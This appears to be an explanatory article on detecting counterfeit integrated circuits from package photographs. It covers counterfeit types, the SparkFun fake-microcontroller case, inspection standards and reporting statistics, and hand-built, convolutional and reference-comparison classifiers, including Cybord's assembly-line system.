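# Detecting counterfeit chips from package images with deep learning: reliability, synthetic training data and poisoned training sets

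## Counterfeit chips and the traces they leave on the package

An integrated circuit (IC), or chip, is an electronic circuit on a small piece of silicon. The manufacturer seals the silicon in a package, a moulded body with metal leads or pads for connections and a printed or engraved marking on top. Buyers normally see only the package, so chips are easy to misrepresent. Dishonest traders sell used chips as new, ordinary chips as high-grade, and copies as originals. Such a chip may work at first and then fail early, possibly in a car, medical device or aircraft.

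Inspectors have long searched for counterfeit chips with a microscope. To automate part of this work, researchers and companies now build image classifiers, computer models that sort photographs of packages into genuine and suspect. Even with better computing, these models can only find counterfeits that look different from genuine chips on the outside.

### Kinds of counterfeit

*Counterfeit Integrated Circuits*, a 2014 survey by Guin, Huang and colleagues, sets out the standard taxonomy of seven types of counterfeit chip. The types differ considerably in what a camera can detect.

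Recycled parts are chips removed from used circuit boards and sold as new. Their packages often show signs of desoldering, such as deformed leads, foreign material on the leads, and scratches on the body. Remarked parts carry a new marking in place of the original, which passes the chip off as another type, date or grade (for example, industrial or military instead of commercial). The evidence of remarking is in the marking and the surface around it. Many recycled parts are also remarked.

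Together these two account for more than 80% of counterfeit incidents, according to Guin and colleagues, which favours inspection by photograph. But the figure covers only detected incidents, and a counterfeit that leaves no trace is less likely to be counted.

Cloned parts are unauthorised copies of a design, which the counterfeiter gets by reverse engineering or from stolen design files. The package may reveal a clone because its maker has to imitate the genuine mould, logo and lettering, but a careful imitation leaves few visible differences. Overproduced parts are harder to detect from the package. A factory or test site with access to the design makes more chips than its contract allows and sells the surplus, which can come off the same line, in the same package, as the legitimate chips. Out-of-specification parts, which failed the maker's tests but reached the market anyway, are similarly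 hard to detect because their fault is usually in the silicon.

Forged documents, such as a false certificate of conformity, can accompany an unaltered chip, so a photograph helps only if the chip's marking contradicts them. The survey's last type, tampered parts, covers deliberate changes to the silicon, package or software, most of which don't show in a photograph either.

### The SparkFun microcontrollers

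In 2010 SparkFun, an electronics retailer in Colorado, received a reel of falsely marked chips, which it described in *ATmega Slugs*. Stocks of the ATmega328, a microcontroller (a small computer on one chip) made by Atmel, had run short in December 2009, so SparkFun ordered the chip from a supplier it had never used. The reel's labels were convincing, and the parts looked roughly right. The top marking carried the date code 0723, meaning week 23 of 2007. But the thickness and the markings on the back did not match those of a genuine part. SparkFun built a few test units, and none worked.

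Identifying the contents took longer. SparkFun's first attempt to open the package seemed to show only copper. SparkFun's *Revisiting the Counterfeit ATMega328s* reports that a customer then ran his own tests and found silicon and gold bonding wires inside. SparkFun also had a fake and a genuine part X-rayed with a dentist's help, and they looked much alike inside. Atmel's laboratory opened three of the parts and found the name of another manufacturer, ON Semiconductor, on the silicon. According to SparkFun's last post on the case, ON Semiconductor identified the chip as a voltage-regulator controller for Intel processors. Someone had put an Atmel marking on an unrelated part in the same style of package.

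The most instructive detail is the date code, 0723, which looks normal in a photograph but is wrong because Atmel was not yet making the part in volume. Seidle, in *Dear ON Semiconductor*, quotes Atmel's production facility as saying that volume production began towards the end of 2007, so the earliest codes should have been around 0748. Both an inspector and a machine would need that record to detect the fault. SparkFun found the mismatch in thickness and back marking because it had genuine chips to compare with the suspect ones. The word "Taiwan" on the underside of the fakes also looked suspicious until SparkFun found it on the real part.

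### What inspectors look for

The table below lists the signs that inspectors check most often. Guin and colleagues illustrate several of them with photographs from the aerospace company Honeywell. Hardly any of these signs proves a counterfeit on its own, so the right-hand column gives ordinary explanations for them.

| Sign | What the inspector sees | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Scratches | Scrapes on the body, often from earlier use | Handling, trays, test sockets |
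| Ghost marking | Faint remains of an earlier marking under the present one | A correction by the manufacturer |
| Colour or texture variation | Patches, or parts within one lot, that differ in shade or roughness | A new moulding compound; uneven light |
| Indent mismatch | Moulded dimples, such as the one beside pin 1, that differ in size, depth or finish from those of a genuine part | A different mould or assembly plant |
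| Corrosion | Discoloured or oxidised leads | Long or damp storage |
| Bent or reworked leads | Leads out of line, solder residue, peeling plating | Rough handling |
| Heat-sink mark | The outline of a cooling block on the package | Few, for a part on sale as new |
| Invalid date code | A week in the future, or one in which the maker did not produce the part | A misread character; an unusual code format |

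An inspector can see a scratch or a bent lead by looking at a single part. Colour, texture and indents are hard to judge without comparing the part with a reference part (a chip that the inspector trusts to be genuine) or the rest of the lot. To verify a date code, the inspector has to check production records. A system that has only learned to spot surface damage therefore covers only some of these signs.

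### Who inspects, and how

Manufacturers sell chips through authorised distributors to the companies that assemble circuit boards. Buyers can also turn to an open market of independent distributors and brokers when a part is out of production or, as in SparkFun's case, out of stock. Most counterfeits enter the supply chain through this market. The usual advice is to buy only from the manufacturer or its authorised distributors, although authorised distributors have come across counterfeits too.

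Independent distributors inspect parts when they arrive, test laboratories inspect them for a fee, and assemblers check deliveries before the chips go onto boards. ERAI, a private organisation in Florida, collects reports of suspect parts and passes them to its members. These reports give some idea of who catches such parts. Independent distributors reported 48% of the parts in 2025 and test laboratories 32%, according to Akhoundov's *2025 Annual Report*. Contract manufacturers, which assemble boards for other firms, reported 14%. Makers of chips and other components reported 4%, and the companies whose brand is on the finished equipment less than 1%.

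The usual first step is low-power visual inspection. An inspector examines the leads and body under a magnifying lamp or microscope, generally at less than ten times magnification, and records the part number, the lot, date and country codes, and the details of the shipping material. If each chip took one minute, a reel of 2,000 would occupy one person for more than 33 hours. Many of the judgements are also matters of degree, so two inspectors can disagree on whether the same scuffs came from earlier use on a circuit board or careless handling in a warehouse.

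In autumn 2024, nearly every student in one electronics course at Oklahoma State University received a counterfeit TL074, a common amplifier chip, in a laboratory kit. Staff had been seeing faulty ones since 2021, from a vendor with a good reputation. Mehraban, Azmeen-ur-Rahman and Hu (2025) admit in *WIP* that in four years they had not managed to identify the counterfeits by eye. The fake Texas Instruments logo seemed slightly off only in the right light and from the right angle. The difference was plain under a microscope, but Texas Instruments uses more than one version of its logo on genuine parts, which complicates the comparison. The case is encouraging for automated detection in one respect, because the evidence was on the package and better optics revealed it, though an ordinary photograph might well have missed it.

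### How many counterfeits there are

Nobody knows how many counterfeit chips there are. ERAI keeps the most regular count, but it covers only reported parts. Its yearly summaries list 768 suspect counterfeit or otherwise nonconforming parts reported by members and others in 2022, and 786 in 2023. The total rose to 1,055 in 2024, the highest since 2015 according to Akhoundov's *2024 Annual Report*, and fell to 748 in 2025.

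Much of the 2024 peak came from a single batch of 248 parts from the US government, in which the counterfeits were fan assemblies. Akhoundov calculates that without that batch, the fall in 2025 would be about 7%. The count includes capacitors, connectors and other components as well as chips, though programmable logic chips were the largest group in 2025, at more than 15%. Only about 69% of the 2025 total, some 515 parts, fell into the suspect counterfeit categories; the rest failed to conform to specification. Each entry evidently represents a reported part type rather than a single chip, so it may cover a whole reel.

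Obsolete parts made up 60% of the 2025 reports, but 36% were about parts still in production. Of the suspect counterfeits, 24% had passed an electrical test and 12% had failed one, which is a good reason to examine the package as well.

Articles on counterfeit chips often open with much larger figures, such as a counterfeit chip market or a yearly loss of $75 billion or $200 billion. They usually don't explain how these figures were calculated, and the sources they cite tend to cite other sources in turn. Guin and colleagues, for instance, write that legitimate electronics companies lose about $100 billion in revenue to counterfeiting each year. This number comes from an earlier publication and covers electronics companies in general. A few lines later, they cite an estimate that about 1% of semiconductor sales are counterfeit. Chip sales were then around $300 billion a year, so 1% would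 be $3 billion. Mehraban and colleagues write of losses "in the trillions of dollars" and cite two older papers, one of them another survey by Guin.

Worldwide chip sales were roughly $790 billion in 2025, so $75 billion in counterfeit chip sales would equal nearly a tenth of that total, and $200 billion would equal a quarter. Neither figure is believable as a measure of counterfeit chips. The figures may include other goods, or the cost of failures and repairs, but without a definition they can't be used to estimate how often an inspector will encounter a counterfeit.

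### Standards and procurement rules

Most of the inspection standards come from SAE International, an engineering standards body. AS5553 is for equipment manufacturers, AS6081 for independent distributors and AS6496 for authorised distributors. AS6171, published in 2016, covers test methods. It sets the amount of testing according to the risk of the purchase and describes each technique in a separate document. The document on external visual inspection, AS6171/2, also covers remarking, resurfacing and surface texture. A trade association of independent distributors has its own visual inspection guide, IDEA-STD-1010. Before AS6171 came out, Guin and colleagues criticised the existing standards for dealing mainly with recycled and remarked parts and said that none could detect every type of counterfeit. Visual methods still can't, because the surface of an overproduced chip shows no sign that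 it is counterfeit.

A US Department of Defense (DoD) regulation governs where defence contractors buy parts and how they check them. DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46* brought the current text into use on 1 February 2026. Contractors must get parts that are in production or in stock from the original manufacturer, its authorised suppliers, or suppliers that buy exclusively from those two. If these sources cannot supply a part, a contractor may approve another supplier. The contractor must then use established industry standards for inspection, testing and authentication, and takes responsibility for whether the part is genuine. Contractors have further inspection and testing duties when a part comes from anywhere else, or when they cannot confirm that it is new and has not been mixed with used stock.

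Larger contractors, those subject to federal cost accounting standards, must also run a system for detecting and avoiding counterfeits. DoD lists twelve areas the system must cover, including staff training, criteria for accepting and rejecting parts, traceability, and quarantining and reporting suspect parts. The regulation neither requires nor forbids image classifiers, but a contractor that wanted to use one would have to fit it into the inspection standards.

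Another rule, DFARS Case 2022-D011, is less relevant to counterfeit chips than it sounds, because it concerns the circuit boards on which chips sit and the countries where those boards are made. (DFARS is the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, the DoD's procurement rulebook.) The Federal Register's *07/02/2026 Issue* (2026) lists it as "Modifications to Printed Circuit Board Acquisition Restrictions". Congress has prohibited the DoD from buying certain boards from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea starting 1 January 2027, and the July document is an advance notice requesting comments on how to carry this out. The comment period ended on 31 August, according to Crowell's *At Long Last, DoW Signals Rule Implementing PCB Prohibition and Commercial Exemptions* (2026).

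Counterfeits are a minor part of the US Department of Defense's proposed restrictions on buying printed circuit boards. A contractor seeking a waiver would have to submit a testing plan to show, among other things, that no counterfeits are present, according to Redstone GCI's *DoD Seeks Feedback on 9 Areas in the PCB Acquisition Restrictions ANPR* (2026). Crowell adds that contractors and verification laboratories would probably have to keep all verification images for at least ten years. The final rule had not been issued by mid-October, and American industry was split over its timing. Technology companies wanted a 36-month transition for commercial products, while domestic board makers wanted no delay, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) in *美国国防采购要排除中国PCB，本土企业先吵起来了* (2026).

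### Terms from machine learning

A classifier for package photographs is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps that turns an image's pixel values into a score for each class, here genuine or suspect. The steps contain adjustable numbers, often millions of them. During training, a program runs the network on a collection of labelled images, called the training set, compares the scores with the labels, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. A network can do well on these images just by fitting their peculiarities, so developers measure its performance on a separate collection of labelled images, the test set. Both sets are hard to fill for counterfeit chips because few laboratories have many confirmed fakes to photograph.

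Suppose a distributor runs 1,000 chips through a classifier and 50 of them are counterfeit. The classifier flags 60 chips as suspect, and 40 of those are counterfeit. It misses the other 10 counterfeits, so its miss rate is 20%. It also flags 20 of the 950 genuine chips, a false alarm rate of about 2%. Precision is the share of flagged chips that are counterfeit, here 40 out of 60, or 67%. Accuracy is the share of all chips classified correctly, which is 97% here even though the classifier missed one in five counterfeits.

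## Classifiers trained on labelled images of good and suspect parts

A camera photographs the part under a chosen light and magnification, and the inspection program crops and straightens the image. The program then converts the pixels into features, which are measurements of things like texture or edges, and combines them into a score. If the score passes a threshold, the program flags the part as suspect. Engineers wrote the features by hand in the oldest programs, but newer programs learn them from photographs that people have labelled good or defective.

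### From camera to threshold

Lighting is the first concern because a chip package is mostly black plastic with shallow marks. Light from a low angle casts shadows in scratches and engraved letters, while light from straight above can wash them out with glare. This is why the staff at Oklahoma State University could see the flaw in a fake logo only in the right light and from the right angle. One way to avoid glare is to photograph the package in near-infrared light. Ghosh, Ganji and colleagues (2019) did this with a laboratory microscope in *Automated Framework for Unsupervised Counterfeit Integrated Circuit Detection by Physical Inspection*.

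Magnification limits the smallest mark an image can show, and software often discards some of that detail by shrinking the image. Suppose a camera records a package 10 millimetres wide across 2,000 pixels. Each pixel covers 5 micrometres, so a scratch 20 micrometres wide spans four pixels. Shrinking the image to 512 pixels wide reduces the scratch to about one pixel. At 224 pixels, a standard input size for neural networks, the scratch covers less than half a pixel and blends into the surrounding plastic. Developers shrink images anyway because larger ones need more computing and, in some designs, far more adjustable parameters.

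Next the software removes the background and aligns the chip's image with the others. To align them, a step called registration, it shifts, turns and sometimes stretches one image until matching points coincide. Without registration, a program that compares the same spot on two packages may compare a letter with bare plastic.

The classifier usually outputs a score between 0 and 1, and developers have to choose the threshold above which a part counts as suspect. A lower threshold catches more bad parts but also rejects more good ones. Developers should choose it without using the test set, since a threshold that suits the test images may not suit others. Several of the early studies had too few images to do this.

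### Features written by hand

The best-known hand-built feature in this field is the local binary pattern, which describes texture. For each pixel, the program compares the eight neighbours with the pixel in the middle. It writes 1 for a brighter neighbour and 0 for a darker one, then reads the eight digits as a binary number. Ghosh, Lee and colleagues, in *MaGNIFIES*, give an example in which the middle pixel has a brightness of 95:

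| Row | Brightness | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 210, 60, 60 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Middle | 55, centre, 100 | 0, centre, 1 |
| Bottom | 170, 70, 220 | 1, 0, 1 |

Reading the digits row by row gives 10001101, which is 128 + 8 + 4 + 1 = 141. The program repeats this for every pixel and counts how often each code occurs. The resulting histogram describes the surface, so a smooth patch and a sanded patch should produce different counts even if both are the same shade of black.

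The method is appealing because it depends on the order of the brightness values and not on their size. If a stronger lamp adds 20 to every pixel in the example, the code is still 141. Moving the lamp to the other side can change the code, because the shadows move and neighbours that were darker than the centre may become brighter. Codes from two programs are not always comparable. The 2019 paper by Ghosh, Ganji and colleagues uses the opposite convention, with 1 for a neighbour that is darker than the centre or equal to it, so the same nine pixels would give 114.

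That paper covers every step from image to verdict. Ghosh and colleagues divided each of 40 infrared images of chip surfaces, all 747 pixels square, into 81 blocks. They computed a histogram for every block, using a version of the local binary pattern that does not change when the image rotates. In the simplest setting each histogram had ten bins, so joining the 81 histograms gave 810 numbers per image. Working in blocks keeps some information about where a texture occurs and reduces the effect of small errors in image alignment.

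A clustering program then sorted the lists into groups of similar images without any labels. The first split separated the chips under test from the reference parts, which was easy because the reference parts were of a different chip type. A second, more useful split divided the 23 chips under test into those with matte indents and those with smooth ones. The chips in the matte group were the counterfeits. Ghosh and colleagues report 100% accuracy.

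The result shows that texture codes can pick up an indent mismatch, one of the signs that human inspectors use. It is weak evidence for anything broader, because all the counterfeits had the same fault, the images came from one microscope in one configuration, and a person had to compare the two groups and work out which was suspect. Measuring the total amount of edges on each surface, as a sign of scratches, did not separate the groups.

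Earlier work had also run into problems with edge measurements. In *A Database for Counterfeit Electronics and Automatic Defect Detection*, Asadizanjani, Dunn and colleagues built a scratch detector from standard image filters. The program first found and removed circles, such as moulded dimples. It then marked every place where brightness changed sharply, counted the marked pixels, and reported a scratch if the count exceeded a threshold set by the user. It worked on clearly visible scratches but failed on faint ones and on those close to the package in colour.

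A new background, different lighting or a turned chip could also require a new threshold, and the conditions then had to stay the same for the whole batch. Colour variation needed a separate program. An inspector who wanted to cover the dozen or so signs on a typical checklist would have had to maintain a collection of such programs and adjust each by hand.

### Early neural networks and lead detectors

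Asadizanjani and colleagues hoped that a neural network could replace this collection, and the same paper includes an early attempt. They shrank each photograph from more than 4 million pixels to 512 by 512, flattened it into a column of 262,144 brightness values, and fed it into a network with one hidden layer of 100 units. Its output was close to 1 for a defective chip and close to 0 for a sound one. During training, the program passed each error back through the layers to correct the network's adjustable numbers, or weights.

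The training set consisted of two images, one of a scratched chip and one of an undamaged chip. The connections from the image to the hidden layer alone had about 26 million weights, so the network could easily memorise both images. The test set was four images, all of counterfeit chips, and the paper reports that the network correctly detected scratches on two of them. Because the test included no genuine chips, it could not measure false alarms, and a program that called every chip defective would have done at least as well. The paper is best read as a demonstration that the software ran. According to the paper, more testing had to wait for a new round of imaging.

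Leads are easier to inspect than package surfaces in one respect, because every lead on a chip should have the same shape. In *Automated Detection of Pin Defects on Counterfeit Microelectronics* (2018), Ghosh, Forte and colleagues used this to find bent leads without a reference part. They examined one chip type, the MC74F21N logic chip, under an optical microscope at 100 times magnification. The microscope took images focused at 100 different heights and combined them into a depth map, an image in which brightness represents height.

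The program compared the leads in pairs. It aligned lead B with lead A and measured how similar their three-dimensional shapes were, then repeated the comparison in reverse. Two straight leads gave nearly the same value both ways, but a bent lead and a straight one gave different values because part of the bent lead lay outside the frame. In one such pair, the similarity was 0.59 when the program aligned the bent lead with the straight one, and 0.92 the other way round.

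Across 90 leads, a range of thresholds separated bent from straight leads without error. Ordinary flat images had no such range, since two pictures of the same lead at different focus could look very different. This comparison is the paper's most useful result, and it is evidence against relying on a single photograph to detect bent leads. But Ghosh and colleagues chose the error-free range using the same 90 leads they tested it on, so a new batch could still produce errors.

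Their corrosion detector used only six ordinary side views, two of clean leads and four of corroded ones. For each pixel, the program measured how irregular the brightness was in the surrounding 9-by-9-pixel window, then grouped areas of similar texture. It classified leads with one texture as clean and those with more than one as corroded, and was right on all six images. The rule assumes that clean leads have no tool marks from testing or assembly, or that software can remove the marks first, which may be difficult with parts from several factories.

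Speed and cost were further limits. The microscope produced about two depth maps a minute, and suitable equipment costs $50,000 to $100,000, according to the paper. The paper calls this relatively inexpensive, which is fair compared with an X-ray microscope, but a test laboratory could justify the expense more easily than a small distributor.

### Convolutional networks and transfer learning

The early scratch network had a separate weight for each pixel position, so training it on a scratch in the top left corner did little to help it detect one in the bottom right. A convolutional network avoids this problem by using filters, which are small grids of weights that slide across the image. At each position, the program multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products.

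A filter with the weights −1, 0 and 1 in each of its three rows subtracts the sum of the left column of pixels from the sum of the right column. For the nine pixels in the texture example, the result is (60 + 100 + 220) − (210 + 55 + 170) = −55. A result far from zero means that brightness changes from left to right, as it does at the side of a letter or along an upright scratch. The hand-built edge detectors use much the same arithmetic, but a convolutional network learns its weights during training. It applies the same nine weights everywhere in the image, so the filter can respond to a scratch wherever it lies.

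Each layer of a network applies many filters to the output of the layer before. Filters in the first layers usually respond to edges and spots of colour, and later layers combine these into corners, letters or patches of texture. A final layer turns their output into the score. Nobody has to define a ghost marking in advance, but the training set must contain enough examples.

Ghosh, Lee and colleagues estimate that training requires hundreds of thousands of images, or more, of both genuine and counterfeit parts. No public collection of counterfeit chips is close to that size. Developers usually address the shortage with transfer learning. They start with a network already trained to recognise everyday objects, commonly on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. They keep the early layers, replace the final layer with one that classifies parts as genuine or suspect,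 and train the new layer on chip images. With enough images, adjusting some of the retained layers may also be worthwhile.

Bhure, Nicholas and colleagues applied transfer learning to counterfeit chips in *Automated Transfer Learning Model for Counterfeit IC Detection*, a paper at PAINE (2022), a conference on the physical inspection of electronics. The approach has a weakness for this task because ImageNet networks learned to tell apart objects as different as dogs and lorries, while a genuine chip and a remarked one can differ only in surface grain. The small input images that these networks normally take make that difference even harder to detect.

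### Inspecting every part on an assembly line

The largest collection of component images in published work comes from Cybord, an Israeli company that sells inspection software to electronics factories. Eyal Weiss, its founder and chief technology officer, has written or co-written most of the papers on its system. Cybord uses pictures that the machines on an assembly line already take, instead of building a new camera.

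A pick-and-place machine lifts each component off its reel with a vacuum nozzle, photographs it from below, and sets it on the circuit board. The machine normally uses the photograph only to correct the component's position and angle. Cybord's software copies the image and checks the component for damage. To keep a bad part off the board, it has to return a result before placement, within 10 to 30 milliseconds depending on the machine. The company's first version sent images to remote servers and took about 10 seconds. The current version runs on a server in the factory and takes about 5 milliseconds.

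The view from below shows the leads or solder terminals, where a recycled part may have corrosion, bends or old solder. It also shows some height faults. Weiss (2024) writes in *Advancements in Electronic Component Assembly* that a lead that tilts up or down appears as a trapezoid instead of a rectangle. But the nozzle holds the component by its top, so the picture leaves out the main marking. A remarked chip with clean leads would be hard to detect in this view unless its underside also differed, as it did on SparkFun's fake microcontrollers.

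Cybord first tried popular ImageNet models and found that they memorised the training images. They reached 100% accuracy on those and sometimes did no better than guessing on new ones. Only a few hundred parts among millions were defective, and a defect could be as small as a dot. Cybord's own network is shallower and applies filters of different sizes to the image in parallel, so that a small filter can respond to a speck of corrosion and a large one to a deformed terminal. The network joins the results into one list of features, which a final layer turns into a score. Rotated, flipped and rescaled copies of the images enlarge the training set.

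Weiss compared this network with robust principal component analysis (robust PCA), an older method of finding anomalies. Robust PCA splits a set of aligned images into a part they share and a remainder, and a large remainder suggests a defect. Weiss tested both methods on the same labelled capacitors, resistors, and components in the SOT-23-3, a small package with three leads.

| Test set | Defective parts missed: robust PCA | Defective parts missed: Cybord | Sound parts rejected: robust PCA | Sound parts rejected: Cybord |
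|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitors (51 defective, 610 sound) | 32 | 19 | 83 | 33 |
| Chip resistors (64 defective, 651 sound) | 39 | 24 | 108 | 23 |
| SOT-23-3 (102 defective, 1,054 sound) | 37 | 30 | 71 | 28 |

Cybord's network missed fewer defective parts and rejected fewer sound ones than robust PCA on every component type. Over the three sets, it missed 73 of 217 defective parts, about a third, while robust PCA missed half. It rejected fewer than 4% of the sound parts, compared with 11% for robust PCA. Weiss also mentions tests of encoder–decoder networks, which try to reconstruct a normal image, and puts their best accuracy at about 85%.

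The same paper reports an accuracy above 99.5% for the system on production lines. The system could reach that figure while missing a third of the defects, because nearly every part on a production line is sound. The labelled test is a better guide to what the system misses, but two of its three component types are not chips, and its labels record defects, not counterfeits. Weiss works for Cybord, which sells the system, so an independent test on known counterfeit chips would carry more weight than further results from Cybord's customers.

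The company had collected images of about 4 billion components by early 2024 and more than 6.5 billion by August 2026. A typical production line handles about a million components a day, so the collection covers far more ordinary variation between lots, factories and cameras than any laboratory could photograph. It includes far fewer confirmed counterfeits, because somebody has to find and verify them first.

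Later papers extend the system in two directions. *Real-Time AI-Based Detection and Prevention of Component-Level Failures in Electronic Assembly* (Weiss, 2025) describes a two-stage version. The first stage is deliberately sensitive and picks out anything unusual, and the second classifies what the first has found. Factories can adjust the threshold with what Weiss calls a "quality control knob". The reported settings reject between 59 and 207 parts per million. A pacemaker manufacturer might choose the stricter setting for a cheap capacitor. These rejection rates don't measure how many of the discarded parts were defective, or how many defective parts went onto the board.

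The other extension uses photographs of the top side, which many factories take of each finished board to check that the components are in place. *Secure Hardware Assurance Using Visual AI and Deep Learning* (Weiss, 2025) uses these photographs to look for tampering and substitution. One network, YOLOv12, finds every component and identifies its package type. Another outlines the component's body and solder pads, and the program compares the result with what it has learned from 20 to 100 reference boards. A small convolutional network then sorts each deviation into a category, such as missing, added, rotated, contaminated or reworked.

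Weiss reports an anomaly detection accuracy of over 99%, but most of the detailed scores are for the easier task of finding and outlining components. The networks do this less well on dirty boards than on clean ones. None of the categories is "counterfeit", and a remarked chip of the right size, in the right place and properly soldered, may not differ from the reference boards in any way that the program measures.

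### Why a defect does not prove a counterfeit

In a talk to a symposium on counterfeit parts, Weiss (2022) made Cybord's case for using defect detection against counterfeits. He inferred that, because counterfeits are often recycled or old, the condition of a component and its leads is a good indicator of authenticity. His system had inspected more than 11 million images. It found visible body defects on 290 components per million and corrosion on the leads of more than 1,100 per million.

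Many recycled parts do show wear, but genuine parts wear and corrode too, and Weiss lists bad storage and handling alongside counterfeiting as causes of poor quality. To know how strongly corrosion indicates a counterfeit, one would have to check a sample of corroded parts by other means and count how many were counterfeit. The talk's abstract doesn't include such a figure.

The defect rate is also far below the estimated rate of counterfeiting. Weiss's biography for the same event cites estimates that 5 to 10% of components are counterfeit, or 50,000 to 100,000 per million, while defects and corrosion together affected about 1,400 per million. If the lower estimate held for the factories in the sample, at least 97% of the counterfeits there had neither visible defects nor corrosion, and the inspection would have missed them. More probably, the estimate is far too high for factories of this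 kind. In either case, the defect count does not measure the number of counterfeits.

Recognising that a part came from the wrong manufacturer is closer to detecting a counterfeit. Companies that make the same type of component use different moulds, lettering and lead finishes, and a network can learn these differences. Good training labels are also much easier to get for this task, because a factory's records normally state who made the parts on each reel. Cybord trained part of its system on these differences, and one of its earlier products identified the maker of parts in a sealed reel by photographing them through the cover tape. A reel is suspect if its label names one company but the parts look like another's.

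A mismatch may have an innocent explanation. The factory may have approved a second manufacturer when the first ran short, or a worker may have loaded the wrong reel. The manufacturer may also have moved production to a plant with different moulds, and a network trained on the old parts would probably report the new ones as a mismatch. A photograph alone often can't distinguish these cases from a counterfeit. Purchase records can rule out an approved substitution, and the manufacturer can confirm whether it ever made a part with that appearance. Opening the package may settle the question, as it did when Atmel's laboratory found another company's name on the silicon in SparkFun's parts.

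Cybord's newest method, from August 2026, builds this reasoning into the software. Separate programs examine the marking text, the manufacturer's style, the package body and the leads, and the system checks which explanation fits all the observations. A change in only the date code suggests a new production lot. Another manufacturer's style on an otherwise compatible package is consistent with an approved substitution. Mismatches in the logo, lettering, body and leads together point towards a counterfeit.

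This is much closer than a single score to how a human inspector works, and it gives the inspector something specific to check. The company has so far illustrated the method with individual examples and has not published error rates. The method also depends on up-to-date records of what the factory has approved, because a legitimate substitute can look exactly like an unauthorised one.

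## Methods that compare a chip with genuine references

Counterfeit chips are hard for a network to learn as a single class because they have so little in common. A sanded and remarked amplifier, a chip pulled from an old board and a careful copy of a microcontroller are all counterfeits, but a network trained on only the first two may well accept the third as genuine. Counterfeiters also change their methods, so old examples become less useful. New examples are scarce, partly because the organisations that hold large collections of counterfeit images have little incentive to share them, as Reza and Crandall note in *IC-ChipNet*.

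Genuine chips are much easier to get than counterfeits because a laboratory can buy them from the manufacturer, so several groups have built systems that learn from ordinary or genuine chips and measure how far a new chip departs from them. These systems don't need counterfeits for training, but researchers still need some in testing to measure the miss rate.

### Learned similarity

A useful comparison has to detect small signs of counterfeiting while ignoring larger differences between photographs. Reza, Chen and Crandall (2020) explain in *Deep Neural Network–Based Detection and Verification of Microelectronic Images* that two photographs of the same genuine chip type can look very different because of light, scale or rotation, while a counterfeit may differ only in a slightly imperfect logo. The simplest method, subtracting one photograph from another, would mostly pick up differences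 in lighting.

IC-ChipNet learns such a comparison from pairs of photographs. Two copies of one convolutional network, with identical weights, each receive one photograph and turn it into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers. The program then measures the distance d between the two lists. A label y is 1 if the chips have the same manufacturer and 0 if they do not. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity called the contrastive loss:

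y·d² + (1 − y)·max(0, α − d)²

The first term applies only to pairs of chips from the same maker and shrinks as their embeddings move closer together. The second term applies only to pairs from different makers and shrinks as their embeddings move apart, reaching zero when the distance equals the margin α, which Reza and Crandall set at 0.447.

Two chips from the same maker at a distance of 0.3 have a loss of 0.3² = 0.09. Two chips from different makers at a distance of 0.2 are too close, so their loss is (0.447 − 0.2)², or about 0.061. If those two were 0.5 apart, their loss would be zero, and training would not move them.

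The full loss also includes a classification term for each photograph, which penalises the network for naming the wrong manufacturer. To identify a new chip's manufacturer, the program takes a majority vote among the most similar training images. The best network trained with the full loss named the right manufacturer, out of 27, for 83.69% of the test images. The best network trained with the contrastive loss alone scored 37.88%, well below the 60.08% of an ImageNet network with no chip training. For each network, Reza and Crandall report the score for whichever number of voting images worked best on the test images, so the figures may be slightly too high.

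None of this tests whether a chip is genuine, because Reza and Crandall collected their photographs from the web and labelled each chip by its logo, text or other markings. If the collection had included one of SparkFun's relabelled voltage controllers, the dataset would have counted "Atmel" as the correct answer. A network that recognises a company by its logo will accept any part with a good copy of that logo.

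Reza and Crandall also shrank every photograph to 64 by 64 pixels, well below the standard size, at which fine scratches already disappear. This resolution may be enough to tell one company's lettering from another's, but it removes most of the surface detail an inspector would examine.

A second experiment, closer to an inspector's task, tested whether a network could tell if two photographs showed chips from the same manufacturer. The best network was right on 94.23% of 572 pairs. But Reza and Crandall cut both chips in each matching pair from a single photograph, while each non-matching pair combined different photographs. Matching chips therefore shared a camera and a light source, which could have helped the network classify some of the pairs. They also chose the best threshold using the same 572 pairs.

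A fairer test would pair images of genuine chips with images of counterfeits of the same type, taken with several cameras. Reza and Crandall reasonably see their network mainly as a starting point for such work, to be fine-tuned once enough images of counterfeits exist.

### Texture outliers

Anomaly detection compares each chip with a range of normal variation instead of a single reference photograph. The program measures many chips and flags those outside the range.

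The 2019 framework that separated chips with matte indents from chips with smooth ones compares the chips under test with reference parts. Ghosh and colleagues grouped the texture histograms with k-means, which assigns each chip to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats. They chose the number of groups with the silhouette index, which compares a chip's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. A value near 1 means tight, well-separated groups. Splitting the chips under test into two groups gave 0.91, but splitting the reference parts the same way gave only 0.63. This suggested that only the chips under test contained two distinct kinds.

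Ghosh and colleagues measured how much the histograms varied within each group and used the variance of the reference parts as the threshold for deciding which group was suspect. The average variance was 2,880 for the reference parts and 4,380 for the chips under test. The rule is convenient because the reference parts don't have to be the same type as the chips under test.

Uneven texture is an imperfect sign of counterfeiting. Genuine chips from two factories could exceed the method's threshold, and a batch of counterfeits resurfaced in the same way could stay below it.

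Ghosh, Botero and colleagues, in *Automated Detection and Localization of Counterfeit Chip Defects by Texture Analysis*, eliminated the final manual comparison of the groups. They photographed 25 chips in infrared light and divided each image into a grid of blocks. For each block, the program measured how strongly the surface resembled stripes of five widths in eight directions and summarised the result in 280 numbers.

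It then calculated two distances for each block. The first is the distance from the average block at the same position on all the chips, which can reveal a patch that the other chips lack. The second is the distance from the average of all blocks on the same chip, which can reveal sanding or recoating on only part of the package. The blocks with the largest distances also show the inspector where to look.

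The program used these distances to compute a local outlier factor for each chip, which compares the density of chips around it with the density around its neighbours. A chip in the middle of a group scores about 1, and an isolated chip scores higher. Ghosh and colleagues set the threshold at the highest score of any genuine chip. With a grid of 10 by 10 blocks, the threshold was 1.018 and the lowest score of any defective chip was 1.184, which gave the reported accuracy of 100%.

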